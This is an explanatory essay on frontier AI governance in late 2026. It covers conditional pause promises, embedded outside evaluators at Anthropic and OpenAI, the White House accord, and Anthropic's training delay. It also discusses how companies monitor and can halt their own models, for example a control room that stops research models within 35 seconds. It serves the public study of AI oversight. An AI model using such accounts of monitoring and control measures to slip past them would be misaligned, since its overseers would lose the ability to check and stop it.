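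### Promises that wait for other promises

A conditional commitment is a promise to adopt a restraint if specified others adopt it too. Under the competitor-baseline argument, a developer builds because its rivals do, which gives them another reason to continue. Offering to stop if they stop has the opposite effect. Every developer could make that offer at the same time, and if they trusted one another, they would all get what they say they want.

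Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can both keep their word without ever pausing. The promise needs a date or a trigger. Many treaties enter into force once a set number of countries have ratified them. Developers could similarly sign an agreement to pause that takes effect a month after the last named company joins, so that a company could sign early without falling behind.

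The promise also has to cover the right companies. Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model. If each competitor independently has a 90% chance of providing that evidence, the condition has a 73% chance of being met with three competitors and a 59% chance with five. A single secretive company can free all the others from their promises, and it may have a commercial reason to let the race continue. Developers could reduce this problem by making their promises depend only on rivals close enough to overtake them, or by agreeing to slow down a little if a few companies join and more if others follow.

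A company gives up nothing by making a conditional promise if it expects the condition never to be met. One test is to ask what the company would want if everyone else agreed. The writer Scott Alexander has asked AI leaders whether they would favour a pause that included all the relevant parties. thezvi would like Amodei to answer, because only some of Amodei's reasons against pausing concern rivals.

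Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. The first reason would disappear if China stopped too, but the other two would remain. If those are enough for him to reject a universal pause, then Anthropic would keep building even without rivals, and the competitor-baseline argument is only part of its case. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise doesn't depend on rivals, but Anthropic alone would decide when it applied.

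### What the companies have carried out

Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause in June 2026, and the idea of a managed slowdown later took its name from an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Until someone can check which companies have slowed down, a company gives up little by saying that they all should do so together. Checking requires seeing what a company is running, because the same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one, and an outsider who sees a busy data centre can't tell which they are doing.

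That is why Amodei began his September plan with embedded outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised them employee-like access. He calls these evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would also report incidents. Giving them access is the only step of the plan that Anthropic promised to take without waiting for others.

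In the plan's next step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate to set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even when each would prefer to be careful. In his last step, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, and inspectors would have to verify what was happening in data centres that a foreign state controlled.

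By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce for a pilot in which they are to assess its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for a secure on-site workplace, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These are the right subjects, because an evaluator who can't talk to staff may miss what the records leave out, and one who hopes to work for the company later may be reluctant to criticise it.

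thezvi judged on 2 December that neither company had delivered the employee-like access it had promised. He thinks that letting outsiders in is a good thing in itself, but that companies hold back because they have intellectual property to protect. This matters for a pause, because an evaluator who may inspect only selected models and records can confirm that a particular run has stopped but not that the company has no other.

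The White House accord of 29 September included companies that had made no such commitment. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the accord called for steps similar to embedded evaluation. A useful audit would need one standard for all six signatories, an auditor the company couldn't easily replace, and published findings.

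The table shows how far each measure had got.

| Measure | What outsiders would have to check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pause | That every participant has stopped the agreed kinds of training | A proposal |
| Embedded evaluators | That they can see internal models, logs and training, and publish what they find | Work under way at Anthropic; a pilot at OpenAI |
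| Common limits in democratic countries | That all companies measure capability and safeguards in the same way | Separate proposals from Amodei and OpenAI |
| Coordination with China | Chips, data centres and training in both countries | A hotline for reporting incidents |
| White House accord | That auditors are independent and companies act on their findings | Six signatories; no legal force |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | When it had planned to start training, and when it starts | Announced; training due to begin in January |

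OpenAI has also slowed some of its work without waiting for an agreement. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, it cites its training pause and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of pacing. It says it now requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, during training. It has also built a control room that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command, which makes a pause easier to carry out, though outsiders still need to know whether anyone has given the command.

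Anthropic was more cautious when it addressed investors. According to thezvi's review of the prospectus for its share sale, the company said it would host embedded evaluators but that the rest of the slowdown had to involve the whole industry. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use its own AI to build better AI. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also acknowledged in the prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, said Anthropic was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

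Anthropic's contracts make a long pause expensive. It has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of the deals. It could use the chips to serve customers during a pause, but it would earn less from them if its models fell behind. Shareholders could hardly force it to keep going, though, because the founders collectively control a share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Anthropic therefore can't plausibly blame the stock market if it decides to race.

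Soon after the shares began trading, Anthropic went somewhat further than the prospectus had suggested. Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and said it had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

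A six-week delay is a real setback for a company in a close race, though almost nine such delays would be needed to gain one of the extra years that Amodei hopes for. A delay is also hard to confirm, because a developer could announce one for a run it wasn't ready to start. Evaluators who had seen the original schedule could rule that out.

Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days after it trains a new model before using it for research on the capabilities of the next one. To verify this, evaluators would need detailed records of how employees and AI agents use the new model internally. Anthropic's scaling policy includes a plan to log all its critical AI development work, which would supply such records if evaluators could see them. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on everyone, with a minimum more than four times as long as Anthropic's.
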